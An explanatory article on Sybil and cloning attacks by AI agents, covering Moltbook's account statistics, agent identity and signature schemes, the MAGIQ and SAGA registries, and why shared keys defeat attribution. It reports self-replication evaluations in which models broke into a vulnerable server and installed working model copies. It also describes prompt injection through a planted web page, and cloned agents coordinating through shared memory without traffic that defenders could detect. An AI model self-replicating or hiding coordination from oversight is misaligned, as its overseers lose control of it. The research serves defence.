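# Sybil attacks by cloned AI agents: shared keys, identity schemes and usage limits

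## Agents, keys and identities

In a Sybil attack, one party operates many identities that others take for independent parties. The usual target is a system that treats each identity as a separate participant, such as a vote, a reputation score or a free allowance for each new account. The name comes from *Sybil*, a book about a woman diagnosed with multiple personalities. Brian Zill of Microsoft Research suggested it in or before 2002, the year John Douceur used it as the title of a paper. AI agents, programs that use an AI model to plan and act on somebody's behalf, make the attack easier because an operator can start another agent in seconds, or copy an existing one to a new machine together with its keys and memory.

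### Counting the agents on Moltbook

Moltbook is a forum for AI agents. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched it on 28 January 2026, and Meta agreed to buy it that March, the broadcaster DW reported. Agents post, comment and vote, and the rules allow humans only to watch. Within days the site displayed about 1.5 million registered agents. The cloud security firm Wiz then found that anyone could read the site's database. Wiz's disclosure, *Hacking Moltbook*, reports roughly 17,000 human owners, or 88 agents per owner. Wiz found no limit on how fast someone could register agents, and no check that an "agent" was an AI rather than a person with a script.

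The ratio of 88 is all registrations divided by all owner accounts, so a few people can change it substantially. According to eWeek's *Inside Moltbook*, the Wiz researcher Gal Nagli said he had registered 500,000 accounts with a single agent. If the total still included those accounts, his test contributed about 29 of the 88. Nolan (2026) reports in *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots* that Nagli also said he could register a million agents in minutes.

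An agent could also register without an owner. The agent sends one web request and receives a key, and a human claims it afterwards by posting a tweet, according to *Moltbook*, a copy of the site's instructions to agents on the add-on marketplace ClawHub. The stated rule is "One bot per X account". If Moltbook enforced that rule, 17,000 owners held about 17,000 claimed agents, and almost all the others had no owner on record. Wiz doesn't separate claimed from unclaimed agents, but other figures tend to support this. In *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found 20,894 agents that had posted by 2 February, of which 17,745 had a link to an X account. In late April the site's own counter showed about 205,000 "human-verified" agents out of 2.9 million. Luo and colleagues instead explain the dormant accounts as agents that the site created automatically when an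 owner signed up, but this is hard to reconcile with the instructions, under which the agent signs up first. Scripts created the unclaimed accounts, but the database doesn't show who ran them.

*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) counted only about 185,000 agents that posted or commented, some 12% of the 1.5 million registered. Agents that only voted would not appear in that count. The number of people behind the agents may well be smaller than 17,000, since one person can have several owner accounts. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, identified 18,651 owner accounts on X and found that 30.9% of them had no followers, which Li takes as a sign of disposable accounts.

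One person can reasonably run separate agents for mail, calendar and experiments, so none of this amounts to an attack. Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook* describes an agent that registered a second account because its memory no longer contained the first. Problems arise when others treat the names as independent. Moltbook gave them many opportunities to do so, because upvotes and a "karma" score helped determine what agents saw. Tran (2026) notes in *Lessons from Moltbook* that a handful of operators could inflate a population that looks independent.

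Li found four accounts that may have been controlled by one person. They wrote 131,399 comments, 32% of all those in the first part of the dataset, and nearly all of them on 5 February. When two or more of the four commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. ClawHub's copy of the rules limits each agent to 50 comments a day, so either the limit came later or nobody enforced it. Li concludes that one person controlled all four accounts, but also found that their comments were more varied than ordinary agents' comments, which Li admits counts against a single operator. The accounts seem likely to have used common scripting, but it is less certain that one person was behind them.

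### What a copy takes with it

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes three components of an agent: the model, a "harness" that runs the loop of planning, acting and observing the result, and a "scaffold" that adds tools and memory. For questions of identity, it is more useful to divide the agent into model, instructions, memory and credentials, and ask whether an attacker can copy each one.

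Alice, for example, has an agent that manages her calendar. Tran notes that many Moltbook accounts were personal agents with similar jobs. If the model is a file on Alice's own computer, it can be copied like any other file. More often, a company hosts the model and Alice's agent holds only an access key. An attacker cannot copy the hosted model, but can copy the key or open an account with the same company and rent the same model.

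An agent's instructions are text. *When Agents Talk* (2026) reports that on Moltbook, files with names like SOUL.md and HEARTBEAT.md set an agent's personality and posting rules, and MEMORY.md helped maintain continuity between sessions. Anyone who can read such files can copy them. An agent's memory also grows through use. Luo and colleagues describe agents that accumulate context from their owners' questions and corrections, and from documents on the owners' machines. A copy of Alice's agent therefore starts with everything the original had stored about her, such as details about her dentist and her dislike of morning meetings. The two then diverge, because each stores only what happens to it.

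Credentials are the part that matters most here, and on Moltbook they were as easy to copy as the rest. The instructions on ClawHub tell the agent "Your API key is your identity" and recommend saving the key in an ordinary file. (An API key is a long random string that a program sends with each request to show which account it is using.)

The copy runs on a different device, usually with a different network address. It cannot control records that other parties keep or take a key from a chip built never to release it. But Alice's good standing with the people her agent deals with is attached to the agent's name, so any copy that can use the name benefits from it.

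### How Bob's agent checks a message

Suppose Alice's agent sends Bob's agent the message "Can Bob meet on Thursday at three?" Bob's agent needs a way to check where the message came from.

An API key can identify an agent to a website because the website issued the key and can look it up. It is unsuitable for identifying agents to each other. If Alice's agent sent its key to Bob's agent, Bob's agent could use the key to pose as Alice's.

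Digital signatures avoid this. Alice's agent generates a pair of keys: a secret key *sk*, which it keeps, and a public key *pk*, which it gives to everyone. Computing *pk* from *sk* is easy, and computing *sk* from *pk* is infeasible with any known method. To sign a message *m*, the agent computes

*s* = Sign(*sk*, *m*)

and sends *m* and *s* together. Bob's agent runs Verify(*pk*, *m*, *s*), which accepts or rejects. If anyone changes the message, even from Thursday to Friday, verification fails. Without *sk* nobody can produce an *s* that passes. The message should also contain a date or a fresh random number, since otherwise an eavesdropper could record it and send it again next week with a perfectly valid signature.

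A message authentication code does a similar job with one shared secret in place of a key pair. The two agents agree on a secret *k* at the start of their conversation, and Alice's agent attaches a tag

*t* = MAC(*k*, *m*)

to each message. Bob's agent computes the same tag and compares. This is much faster than signing, so many systems use signatures once, while agreeing on *k*, and authentication codes after that. The price is that the tag convinces only Bob. Both sides hold *k*, so Bob could have made the tag himself, and he cannot use it to prove to a third party that Alice's agent proposed the meeting. With a signature he can at least prove that someone with *sk* did.

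With either method, Bob's agent cannot tell whether the public key it first received with the label "Alice" belongs to Alice. A stranger, Mallory, could have sent her own public key with the same label. A certificate solves this problem. It is a statement signed by a party that Bob already trusts, such as "the name alice-calendar belongs to public key *pk* until 31 December". Bob's agent needs that party's public key in advance. It uses that key to check the certificate, then uses the key in the certificate to check the message.

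A registry is the service that admits agents, decides which names they get, and stores their names, keys and rules. It may issue certificates itself or answer queries about who holds which name or key. It can also withdraw a key that has leaked. How reliable its records are depends on what it checks before admitting an agent. Moltbook was a very permissive registry. It gave a name and a key to any program that requested them, and the tweet that tied the name to an owner came later or not at all.

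When all the checks pass, Bob's agent knows that something with access to Alice's secret key signed this message. It does not know which device signed it, whether Alice would have approved, or what other names she may be using.

### Many names, many copies and stolen names

That gap leaves room for three situations that discussions of fake agents often run together.

One operator may hold many names. Suppose Mallory registers fifty agents, each with its own key pair, and has them all praise the same restaurant on a review service that Bob's agent consults. This is a Sybil attack in the strict sense. Every signature is valid and every certificate is correct, because Mallory holds all fifty keys. Bob wrongly believes that fifty names mean fifty opinions, and stronger cryptography does nothing to correct that. Any defence has to come from how the registry gives out names or how the review service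 weighs them.

Several running copies of an agent can share one name. If Alice installs her calendar agent on her phone and her laptop with the same secret key, Bob's agent will see a single correspondent that responds quickly. This is the opposite counting error, in which several programs pass for one. It is harmless in Alice's case, but becomes harmful when an attacker makes the copies, as the next section discusses, or when a service gives each name a fixed allowance and each copy uses the full amount. Copies can also contribute to an ordinary Sybil attack if each one obtains names of its own.

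An attacker can also steal an existing agent's name instead of registering a new one. The Moltbook database contained every agent's API key, and Wiz writes that a single request with one of these keys was enough to take over an account, including the well-known ones with high karma. The thief then has a name that others already trust, and the real owner is blamed for what follows. Limits on registration would not have helped the owners of hijacked agents, but new keys would. Moltbook closed the holes within hours of Wiz's report, and Li reports that when the site came back online after about 44 hours, it had reset every agent's token, which made any stolen ones useless.

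A single incident can combine identity theft, cloning and a Sybil attack. For example, an attacker might break into Alice's laptop, copy her agent to ten servers and use each copy to register five new accounts. Replacing Alice's key would lock out the ten copies but wouldn't affect the fifty new accounts.

### Four different counts

The number of agents can therefore mean at least four things. A service might need to count instances (running copies), identities (names that others recognise), owners (the people or organisations on whose authority the agents act) or distinct people.

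Suppose Alice runs her calendar agent on her phone, her laptop and a rented server, all under the name alice-calendar. Her one-woman design company owns two more agents, one for bookings and one for invoices, each with its own name and a single running copy. That makes five instances, three identities, two owners (Alice and the company) and one person.

Mallory might steal a copy of alice-calendar and run it on her own machine. Or she might write a single program that operates under a hundred new names, much as Nagli's one agent registered half a million accounts. The table counts Mallory as the owner of whatever she directs.

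| Situation | Instances | Identities | Owners | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's agents | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Mallory runs a stolen copy | 6 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Mallory registers a hundred names | 6 | 103 | 3 | 2 |

The two attacks differ only in the number of identities. A registry can read that number from its own records, and a stolen copy does not change it. The other columns are harder to fill in. A registry's ownership records are only as reliable as its checks. Mallory could register her hundred names under a hundred disposable accounts, and the records would then show 102 owners when there are three.

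Which count matters depends on the purpose. A server operator managing load needs to count instances. Someone replying to a message needs an identity, a court awarding damages needs an owner, and a pollster needs distinct people. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, distinguish "thin" identity, which ties each action to a responsible human, from "thick" identity, which sorts AI systems into stable units with coherent goals of their own. Thin identity is close to the count of owners, while thick identity matches none of these four counts. They open with a story in which an agent starts seventeen copies of itself to repair a slow home network, and ask whether the result is one agent or eighteen. There are eighteen instances and one owner, and the number of identities depends on whether the copies share the original's key. No key or certificate can establish whether all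 eighteen pursue a single goal.

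## How one corrupted agent becomes many

Suppose Mallory gets control of Alice's calendar agent once, perhaps through malware on Alice's laptop. She can then run as many copies of it as she has machines for. *MAGIQ* (Avizheh, Mallick and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which owners register their agents and limit whom those agents may contact and how much they may send. Its attacker model, which lists what an attacker can do, includes this kind of attack. The system's security claims apply only to attackers who fit that list.

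### The attacker in MAGIQ

MAGIQ's attacker model has a single adversary who directs every corrupted agent, and these agents may pool their secret keys and internal state. This assumption is cautious, since a system that withstands perfectly coordinated attackers should also withstand attackers who don't cooperate. It also means Avizheh and colleagues don't have to explain how the agents coordinate.

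An adversary who corrupts an agent obtains its secret keys and its state. For Alice's agent, that means its signing key, the key for its encrypted connections, any session keys in use, its counters and its memory. From then on the agent may "deviate arbitrarily from the protocol". It can lie, stop responding, or follow every rule until breaking one helps the adversary.

The adversary may also clone the corrupted agent, on the same device or on others, and the clones may hold the original's keys and state. Cloning alone does not make the clones distinct, but Avizheh and colleagues write that it opens the way to Sybil-style attacks if the clones can appear as distinct identities.

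The adversary also controls the network, and can read, delay, drop, replay or insert messages wherever cryptography does not prevent it. This makes clones more useful. The registry lists one network address for each agent, so anyone contacting alice-calendar for the first time would normally reach Alice's own machine. The adversary can instead redirect the caller to a clone, which has the keys to pass as the original. MAGIQ also assumes that the adversary has a quantum computer, so it builds its signatures from hash functions, for which nobody knows a practical quantum attack.

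Avizheh and colleagues assume that the adversary cannot corrupt owners or the authority that certifies their keys, and that trusted hardware protects owners' signing software. These assumptions matter greatly for cloning because Alice's own key signs the public key of each of her agents. A thief who has only an agent's key therefore cannot create more agents in her name. In their performance tests, however, Avizheh and colleagues assumed that owners and agents shared a device. If malware reached an agent on such a device, only the assumed hardware protection would keep it from the owner's key.

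### Corruption that comes late

The security proof covers only "static corruption", in which the adversary chooses which agents to corrupt before the protocol starts and the rest stay honest throughout. Avizheh and colleagues call this a common simplification, and it makes the proof much easier. They compare the real protocol with an idealised one, and show that a simulator can imitate the real one so well that no observer can tell them apart. If the adversary could corrupt an agent partway through, the simulator would have to produce an internal state for that agent that fitted every message already sent.

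AI agents seem especially likely to be corrupted mid-conversation. Alice's agent might be arranging a meeting with Bob's when it opens a web page containing planted instructions. *SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025), an earlier system of the same type, lists among its threats a legitimate agent that an attacker compromises through a website or a tool. If Mallory corrupts an agent before it has talked to anyone, she gets its long-term keys, but if she corrupts it halfway through a negotiation, she also gets a live session key, an unused message allowance and Bob's partial consent.

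MAGIQ's theorem does not cover that moment, although the protocol may still be secure then. Avizheh and colleagues say that a thief who steals an agent's long-term keys cannot recover the keys of earlier sessions, but they leave the proof to future work.

The proof also has no separate case for clones, since its cases differ in which parties to a conversation are corrupt. That is reasonable within the proof, where a corrupt agent is a party whose messages the adversary writes, whether one machine sends them or ten. The number of machines matters more to Alice, who wants to know what happened and how to stop it.

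### The same attacks in SAGA

SAGA treats cloning and Sybil attacks as separate threats, while MAGIQ puts them in one clause. An agent may copy itself, on its own device or another user's, without registering the copy, and give the copy its keys and access tokens. It may instead give them to a different agent that the adversary already controls. Or an attacker may create agents with multiple identities, which Syros and colleagues call a Sybil attack.

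If Alice's agent replicates itself, the copy has its instructions and memory, and would probably write to Bob in a familiar tone. If it shares its keys instead, the agent that receives them could run on another model and know nothing about Alice. The signatures and tokens would look the same to Bob's agent in both cases. Syros and colleagues therefore give much the same answer to both threats, which is that whatever holds the keys can do only what the original could do, and only until its tokens run out or somebody blocks the name.

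One proposed defense against Sybil attacks is to require every agent to register and have a unique identifier. This is unconvincing on its own, because one person can register fifty unique names. Any real protection has to come from checking the person who registers.

Syros and colleagues tested SAGA against eight adversarial agents. One tried to register copies of itself and failed because registration required human verification. But the researchers had assumed that the adversary could not get past this verification, so the test shows that the software applies the check, not that the check would stop a determined attacker.

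### Copies that keep Alice's name

Suppose Mallory now runs copies of alice-calendar on ten servers, all under its existing name. She needs the agent's secret keys, its certificate and registry record, the ten servers and access to a suitable model. She doesn't need anyone's permission, because she isn't asking for a new name.

With ten copies, Mallory can hold ten conversations at once with people who already trust Alice. Syros and colleagues are right that a copy has no powers the original lacked, but ten copies can do ten times as much in the same period unless a single limit covers them all. They still count as only one opinion because they all sign as alice-calendar.

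If Alice deactivates the agent, or Bob blocks it, all ten copies lose the use of the name. They may keep running, but nobody who checks with the registry will start a new conversation with them.

Corrupted copies of an agent can be hard to notice because many copies under one credential can look ordinary. According to Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, one agent configuration may run as thousands of simultaneous instances. They also cite a finding that 45.6% of organisations run their agents on shared API keys. If a service sees one key in use on ten machines, the key may have been stolen, or a company may be running many agents legitimately.

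### Copies that take new names

Mallory could instead have each copy generate a new key pair and apply for its own name. Registering an agent takes the owner's computer about 15 milliseconds in SAGA and 36 seconds in MAGIQ, so even in MAGIQ one computer could register fifty agents in half an hour. The attack therefore depends on whether the registry admits the copies. Moltbook admitted any program that sent a web request. SAGA and MAGIQ require a person with a verified account to sign for each agent.

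Mallory might therefore try to steal Alice's account as well, which would take at least her password and her signing key. But in both systems an agent's full name begins with its owner's identifier, as in "alice@domain.com:calendar", so fifty new agents on Alice's account would all carry her address, and anyone who read their names would see that they had one owner. To pass for independent parties, the copies would need accounts in different people's names, which Mallory would have to forge, buy or borrow.

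If she succeeds, this is a Sybil attack. But the new identities start without Alice's reputation and are on nobody's contact list. They also can't use Alice's tokens under their new names. A SAGA token contains the public key of the agent it was issued to, and in the tests the receiving agent rejected a token that a different agent presented.

So Mallory hardly needs copies for this branch, as she could write fifty new agents from scratch. Copying saves her work and gives every newcomer a memory of who Alice's contacts are and what they care about. It is more useful if she follows both branches at once, because one copy can remain alice-calendar and recommend the newcomers to Bob. Syros and colleagues expect attackers to talk users into adding malicious agents to their contact lists, and a recommendation from Alice's agent would make this easier.

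### What shared state adds

MAGIQ's attacker model simply grants the adversary coordination. Copies with shared state get some of it without exchanging any messages. Suppose Mallory writes a plan into the agent's memory before she copies it: at noon on Friday, ask Alice's contacts for their home addresses. Every copy then has the same plan and the same contact list. If each also has its own number from one to ten, it can work out which tenth of the list to approach, and no traffic passes between the copies for a defender to intercept. (The number is essential. Ten copies that were identical in every respect would all write to the same people.)

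Shared state also lets one copy continue a conversation that another began. In MAGIQ, each side of a session contributes a random value, *r*₁ and *r*₂, and both sides compute the session key

*k* = *H*(*r*₁, *r*₂)

where *H* is a hash function. They use *k* to authenticate later messages. A session can outlast the encrypted connection that carries it. If the connection closes, the initiating agent opens another and carries on. A copy in another country can do this too, since it has the key for opening the connection as well as *k*. Bob's agent sees a brief interruption and then a message with a valid tag.

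Access tokens work in a similar way. In SAGA, when Bob's agent accepts a contact request from Alice's agent, it issues a token with an expiry time and a maximum number of requests. The token is tied to a key that Alice's agent holds, and any copy of her agent has that key too. If the original obtained a token before the theft, the copies can use its remaining requests until it expires, without contacting the registry. Syros and colleagues accept this risk but try to limit how long it lasts. An agent gets only one key for requesting a token at a time, and owners can set stricter limits, which require more frequent contact with the registry.

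### Where copies drift apart

The copies' keys diverge along with their memories. If one copy agrees a session key with Carol's agent, the other nine don't know it. Otsuka and colleagues point out that the same model can give different outputs for the same input, so even copies with identical memories may carry out a plan differently. One copy might ask Carol for her address, while another decides that the request would look suspicious.

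Some of the shared state works for only one copy at a time. Each message in a MAGIQ session carries the next value from a series that the sender fixed at the start, and the recipient accepts the values only in order. If two copies continue the same session independently, the second to write will send a value that the first has already used, and the recipient will refuse it. One copy can take over another's session, but two copies can't both send messages in it unless they coordinate. In SAGA, by contrast, two copies can take turns presenting the same token until their combined requests reach its limit.

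Signatures cause a more serious collision. Avizheh and colleagues use the XMSS scheme for agents' long-term identities. In XMSS, one public key stands for a large set of one-time signing keys, and the signer has to record which ones it has used. Two copies begin with the same record, and an agent signs whenever it opens a session, so both will soon use the same one-time key on different messages. This reuse can give an outsider enough material to forge further signatures, so someone other than Mallory might also be able to impersonate Alice. Reuse also leaves evidence, because each XMSS signature identifies the one-time key that produced it. A careful attacker would avoid reuse by dividing the unused keys among the copies beforehand.

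Mallory can correct most of the drift by having the copies synchronise their memories and counters, but the copies would then have to exchange messages, which a defender could look for.

### Can an agent copy itself?

Mallory can copy the files herself, much as Alice would when moving to a new laptop, so the agent doesn't need to be clever. The task in self-replication evaluations is harder because the AI system has to obtain a machine and get a working model running on it without human help.

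RepliBench, a benchmark from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures this ability with 20 tests. They cover obtaining a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and computing power, installing a copy, and keeping it running. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, gives results for 11 of the tests. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They did best at obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install copies and keep access to the machines. AISI stressed that the tests were simplified, and thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions at that time.

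One RepliBench task, which is also relevant to the second branch, requires the model to pass a "know your customer" check, which financial firms use to verify a client's identity. An agent that could pass real checks like this might also get its copies past the human verification that SAGA relies on.

In *SOCK*, Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues (2025) also tested whether replication persisted and worked in different computing environments. The models' main difficulties were retaining context and making decisions across several agents.

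RepliBench scores each step separately. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) combines the steps by requiring a model to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and leave a working copy of an AI model there. The last column below excludes attempts that the model refused.

| Model | Attempts | Refused | Working copies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
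| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Nov 2025) | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Feb 2026) | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (Aug 2025) | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (Nov 2025) | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (Mar 2026) | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |

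Only the Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download, copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights and installed Qwen3.5-122B instead. The weaker models often had trouble with the copying. Claude Opus 4 broke into the server in all 36 attempts, but transferred the weights in only eight and got a copy working in two. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B produced a chain of three copies, each on a new machine, in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human intervention after the first instruction.

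Each server had one simple flaw and no defences, and the researchers told the model which server to attack. The servers also needed expensive graphics processors. Air and colleagues think finding suitable machines would be the main bottleneck outside the laboratory.

That bottleneck may not last. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), a study for Anthropic, tested replication on cheap devices such as television boxes. A model with 9 billion parameters got an AI model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. According to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole sequence in simplified tests that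 left out some security steps. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to reach the same level by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. In the other team's tests, Qwen3.6-27B, a model in that size range, had already replicated fully in a third of the attempts it didn't refuse, so the two teams' tests probably differ in difficulty.

Air and colleagues told their models to replicate, and they note that AISI has reported no model trying to do so on its own. This only partly reassures Alice, because Mallory can tell a corrupted agent to replicate.

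## Why shared secret keys defeat attribution to a single agent

If Mallory runs copies of Alice's calendar agent on her own machines, anyone who receives a harmful message signed by alice-calendar can't tell from the signature which copy sent it, because all the copies share the same secret key. A longer key or a better signature scheme wouldn't help.

### Same key, same signatures

A signing algorithm takes the secret key *sk*, the message *m* and, in many schemes, some fresh random bits *r*:

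*s* = Sign(*sk*, *m*; *r*)

The device is not among the inputs. If two copies hold the same *sk* and sign the same message, their signatures come from the same probability distribution. In schemes that use no random bits, the two signatures are identical. So for any test *T* that Bob might run on a signature,

Pr[*T*(*s*) accepts | copy 1 signed] = Pr[*T*(*s*) accepts | copy 2 signed]

Whatever Bob believed about the sender after reading the message, he should believe exactly the same after checking the signature. Unlimited computing power wouldn't change this, because there is no hidden difference to find. The message itself may contain clues, such as a delivery address, but whoever runs the copy decides what goes into the message. (XMSS, the scheme MAGIQ uses, is a partial exception, since uncoordinated copies may reuse its one-time keys.)

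Cryptographers define the security of signatures with a game called existential unforgeability under chosen-message attack, or EUF-CMA:

1. A referee generates a key pair and gives the attacker the public key *pk*.
2. The attacker chooses messages *m*₁, …, *m*_q, one at a time, and receives a valid signature on each.
3. The attacker outputs a new message *m*\* with a signature *s*\*, and wins if Verify(*pk*, *m*\*, *s*\*) accepts.

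A scheme is secure if no efficient attacker has more than a negligible chance of winning the game. This is a strong guarantee, since even an attacker who has collected thousands of signatures on messages they chose can't produce one more. But only the referee ever holds *sk* in the game, so the guarantee doesn't cover the case where ten machines hold the key.

Attributing a signature to a particular instance therefore takes two premises. The first, which EUF-CMA supplies, is that only someone with access to *sk* could have produced the signature. The second is that only one instance had access to *sk*, an assumption about how people store and share keys that usually goes unstated. *Liquefaction* (Austgen, Fábrega et al., 2024) uses the term "Single-Entity Address-Ownership" for the equivalent assumption in cryptocurrency, where whoever controls a secret key controls the money at the matching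 address. The paper points out that address blacklists, loyalty discounts and non-transferable badges all depend on this assumption. For agents, MAGIQ's attacker model rules it out by letting clones hold the original's keys.

### One harmful order, three copies

Suppose alice-calendar can also book venues. Alice runs it on her phone and her laptop. On Monday Mallory copies it from the laptop and runs a third copy on a server. On Wednesday Carol, who rents out halls, receives a signed, non-refundable $12,000 order for a hall. Alice says she never wanted a hall.

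Carol can prove that a holder of the agent's key signed this exact order, and the certificate ties that key to the name alice-calendar, so she can attribute the order to that identity. In a system like MAGIQ, where the owner's key signs each agent's public key, Carol can also show that Alice set up the agent, if somebody checked who Alice was when she registered. But Carol can't prove which of the three copies signed the order. If she considered them equally likely before checking the signature, each still has a probability of one third.

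Attribution to the owner only partly succeeds. Alice is the owner on record, but the copy on the server acts on Mallory's authority. Carol has strong evidence, but she can trace the hijacked agent only to Alice, who is the wrong person.

AI agents add a possibility that ordinary key theft doesn't raise, which is that the copy on Alice's own laptop misread an email and booked the hall by mistake. The signature is equally consistent with this, with Mallory placing the order, and with Alice placing it and now regretting it.

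### When the owner blames a thief

Alice tells Carol that a thief took her key. This is true, but she could say the same if she had ordered the hall herself and changed her mind. A dishonest owner could also leak her key after placing the order to make the story more believable. Austgen and colleagues describe a similar fraud, in which someone sends funds to a supposed thief's address, secretly keeps access to it, and then makes an insurance claim.

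If courts always accepted this defence, signed orders would be worth little to Carol, but always rejecting it would make Alice pay for whatever thieves ordered. A registry could compromise by making owners liable for everything signed before they report a theft. This rule settles who pays without having to identify which instance acted. It also gives Alice a good reason to report thefts quickly, but it requires Carol to prove when the order was signed.

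The date on the order doesn't prove this. If Alice revokes the key on Friday, Mallory can still sign an order on Saturday and date it Wednesday. Carol can protect herself by sending a hash of each signed order to a timestamping service as soon as it arrives. The service signs the hash together with the current time, which proves that the order existed by then. A stamp from Wednesday would show that the order came before the revocation. Carol should refuse any order that has no stamp from before Friday, whatever its date.

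Revocation doesn't show which woman signed a message between Monday and Friday, when both could produce valid signatures. Carol has no evidence that the theft took place on Monday, or that it took place at all. MAGIQ's security proof doesn't cover this case, because its idealised certificate authority accepts one registration per party and doesn't allow revocation.

Logs can help identify who sent the order, but their value depends on who keeps them. Carol's server records the network address that the order came from. If it belongs to a data centre that Alice has never used, this supports her story. But if Mallory's malware is still on the laptop, Mallory can route the order through it, and Carol's log will then incriminate Alice. Alice's own logs may contain no such order, but she could have deleted the entry. Depositing a hash of the log with an outsider every hour would show that she hadn't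 altered it later, but not that she had no other copy of the agent running without a log.

The registry's records are harder for either of them to manipulate. In MAGIQ, an agent needs a new authorisation from the registry for each session it opens. If the registry issued five authorisations for sessions with Carol's agent and Alice's devices recorded four, the fifth probably went to a copy, or to a device that Alice hasn't mentioned.

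### Messages that either side could have written

Carol had a signature on the order, but in many systems she would have only an authentication code, computed with a session key that both sides hold. Any copy of either agent that has the session key can produce a valid code, so cloning adds possible authors on both sides.

Some messaging systems use this property deliberately. *Complete Knowledge* (Kelkar, Babel et al., 2023) explains that protocols such as Signal's let either party forge a transcript, so neither can use one as evidence against the other. The paper also describes an attack, found by another team, that removes this protection. Alice generates her session key inside a secure area of her processor, under a program that cannot forge Bob's messages. She can then show a judge that she could not have written Bob's half of the conversation, and Bob notices no difference. The value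 of an authentication code as evidence therefore depends on what the people holding the key can do with it.

MAGIQ aims to produce evidence that convinces outsiders. Avizheh and colleagues imagine a malicious agent asking an honest one to do one step in writing attack code. They want the honest agent to be able to prove its innocence and the malicious agent's owner to be legally responsible. They claim that messages in MAGIQ are "publicly verifiably attributable to their sender agent" and, through that agent, to its owner. The table lists the contents of each part of a session in which Alice's agent contacts Bob's.

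| Part of the session | Protection | What it covers | Who could have made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Registry's signature | Both agents' names and keys | The registry |
| Message limits | Each owner's signature | The number of messages and the end of a counting chain | That owner's signing software |
| Opening message | Signature by Alice's agent | A random value, the limits and the first counting tokens | Any copy of Alice's agent |
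| Bob's reply and everything after it | Authentication code | The requests and responses | Any copy of either agent that has the session key |

The signatures cover everything except the agents' requests to each other. Suppose a copy of Alice's agent asks Bob's agent for help with attack code. Bob can give a judge the session key and a transcript in which every authentication code is correct, but he could have used that key to write the transcript himself, with whatever requests he liked.

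Avizheh and colleagues write that attribution comes from linking each message to a one-time token, the next value in the series that the sender fixed at the start. The series is a chain of hash values

*ρ*ᵢ = *H*(*ρ*ᵢ₋₁, *i*, session, recipient)

and the sender's owner signs the last one. The sender reveals the values in reverse order, and each shows that it has used up another message from its allowance. But the value doesn't depend on what the message says, so Bob could attach it to a different text. He may not even need to wait for the sender to reveal it. The protocol derives the start of the chain from the session number, the two agents' names and an index, and Bob has to recompute this starting value as a final check. Unless some secret goes into the calculation, he can compute the whole chain himself.

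The appendices define accountability more narrowly. In the proof's idealised session, it means that if a corrupted agent breaks the protocol and the session aborts, the output includes that agent's identity. A well-formed request for attack code, sent within the message limit, doesn't break the protocol, so the session continues and no agent is named. There is also no step at which an outsider examines evidence, and the appendix on the encrypted connection describes that connection's authentication as non-transferable. The theorem supports attribution that Bob's agent can rely on during the session, but not public attribution.

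This looks fairly easy to repair. The sender could sign every request with its agent key, or sign a hash of the transcript at the end of the session. Signing every request is safer, because a malicious sender would probably leave before signing at the end, but it is also slower. In MAGIQ's tests, the opening handshake took the initiating agent about 4 milliseconds, while each later message took 0.03 milliseconds. But the current AI models in those tests needed 7 to 30 seconds per task, so a few extra milliseconds per message would hardly matter. Signing every request would also use up the XMSS keys sooner, since a key of the size tested can sign only 65,536 times. Even with this repair, a public signature would lead only to the identity and the owner on record, because any copy of the agent could have made it.

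### Sharing a key without copying it

The assumption of a single holder can fail even when only one copy of the key exists. Mallory could keep alice-calendar's key on one server and let her other programs send it messages to sign. They would all get valid signatures without having the key, and a search for duplicated keys would find nothing.

This needs no special technology if all the programs belong to Mallory. Strangers would be more reluctant to share a key this way, because whoever ran the server could cut them off or misuse the key. Kelkar and colleagues explain how strangers could share one anyway. A program generates the key inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) and signs only what an agreed policy allows. A TEE is a part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read or alter. A group of machines can do the same with multiparty computation, signing jointly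 without any of them having the whole key. Kelkar and colleagues call such a key "encumbered", because people can use it under conditions but nobody knows it.

Austgen and colleagues built a cryptocurrency wallet that works like this. When a user *P* asks for a signature on a message *m*, the wallet evaluates a policy

Γ(*P*, *m*, *st*) = 0 or 1

where *st* is the current state, including what the wallet has signed before. If the result is 1, the wallet records *P* and *m*, computes Sign(*sk*, *m*) and hands over the signature. *P* has no effect on the signature, so outsiders see an ordinary account with one key. A wallet holding 15 ether could let Alice spend 5 and Bob spend 10 in the same week. The record of who requested which signature stays inside the wallet, and even the person who created the account cannot see what the others do with it.

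The prototype runs on a blockchain whose computers execute programs inside TEEs. Setting up a policy cost about five cents, and each later operation cost less than a cent. The wallet waits for proof that one Ethereum transaction has gone through before it signs the next. The average wait was between 49 seconds and 17 minutes, depending on the level of certainty required. Agents couldn't hold a conversation at that speed, but the wait stops people from spending the same money twice, so a service that signed only ordinary messages could skip it.

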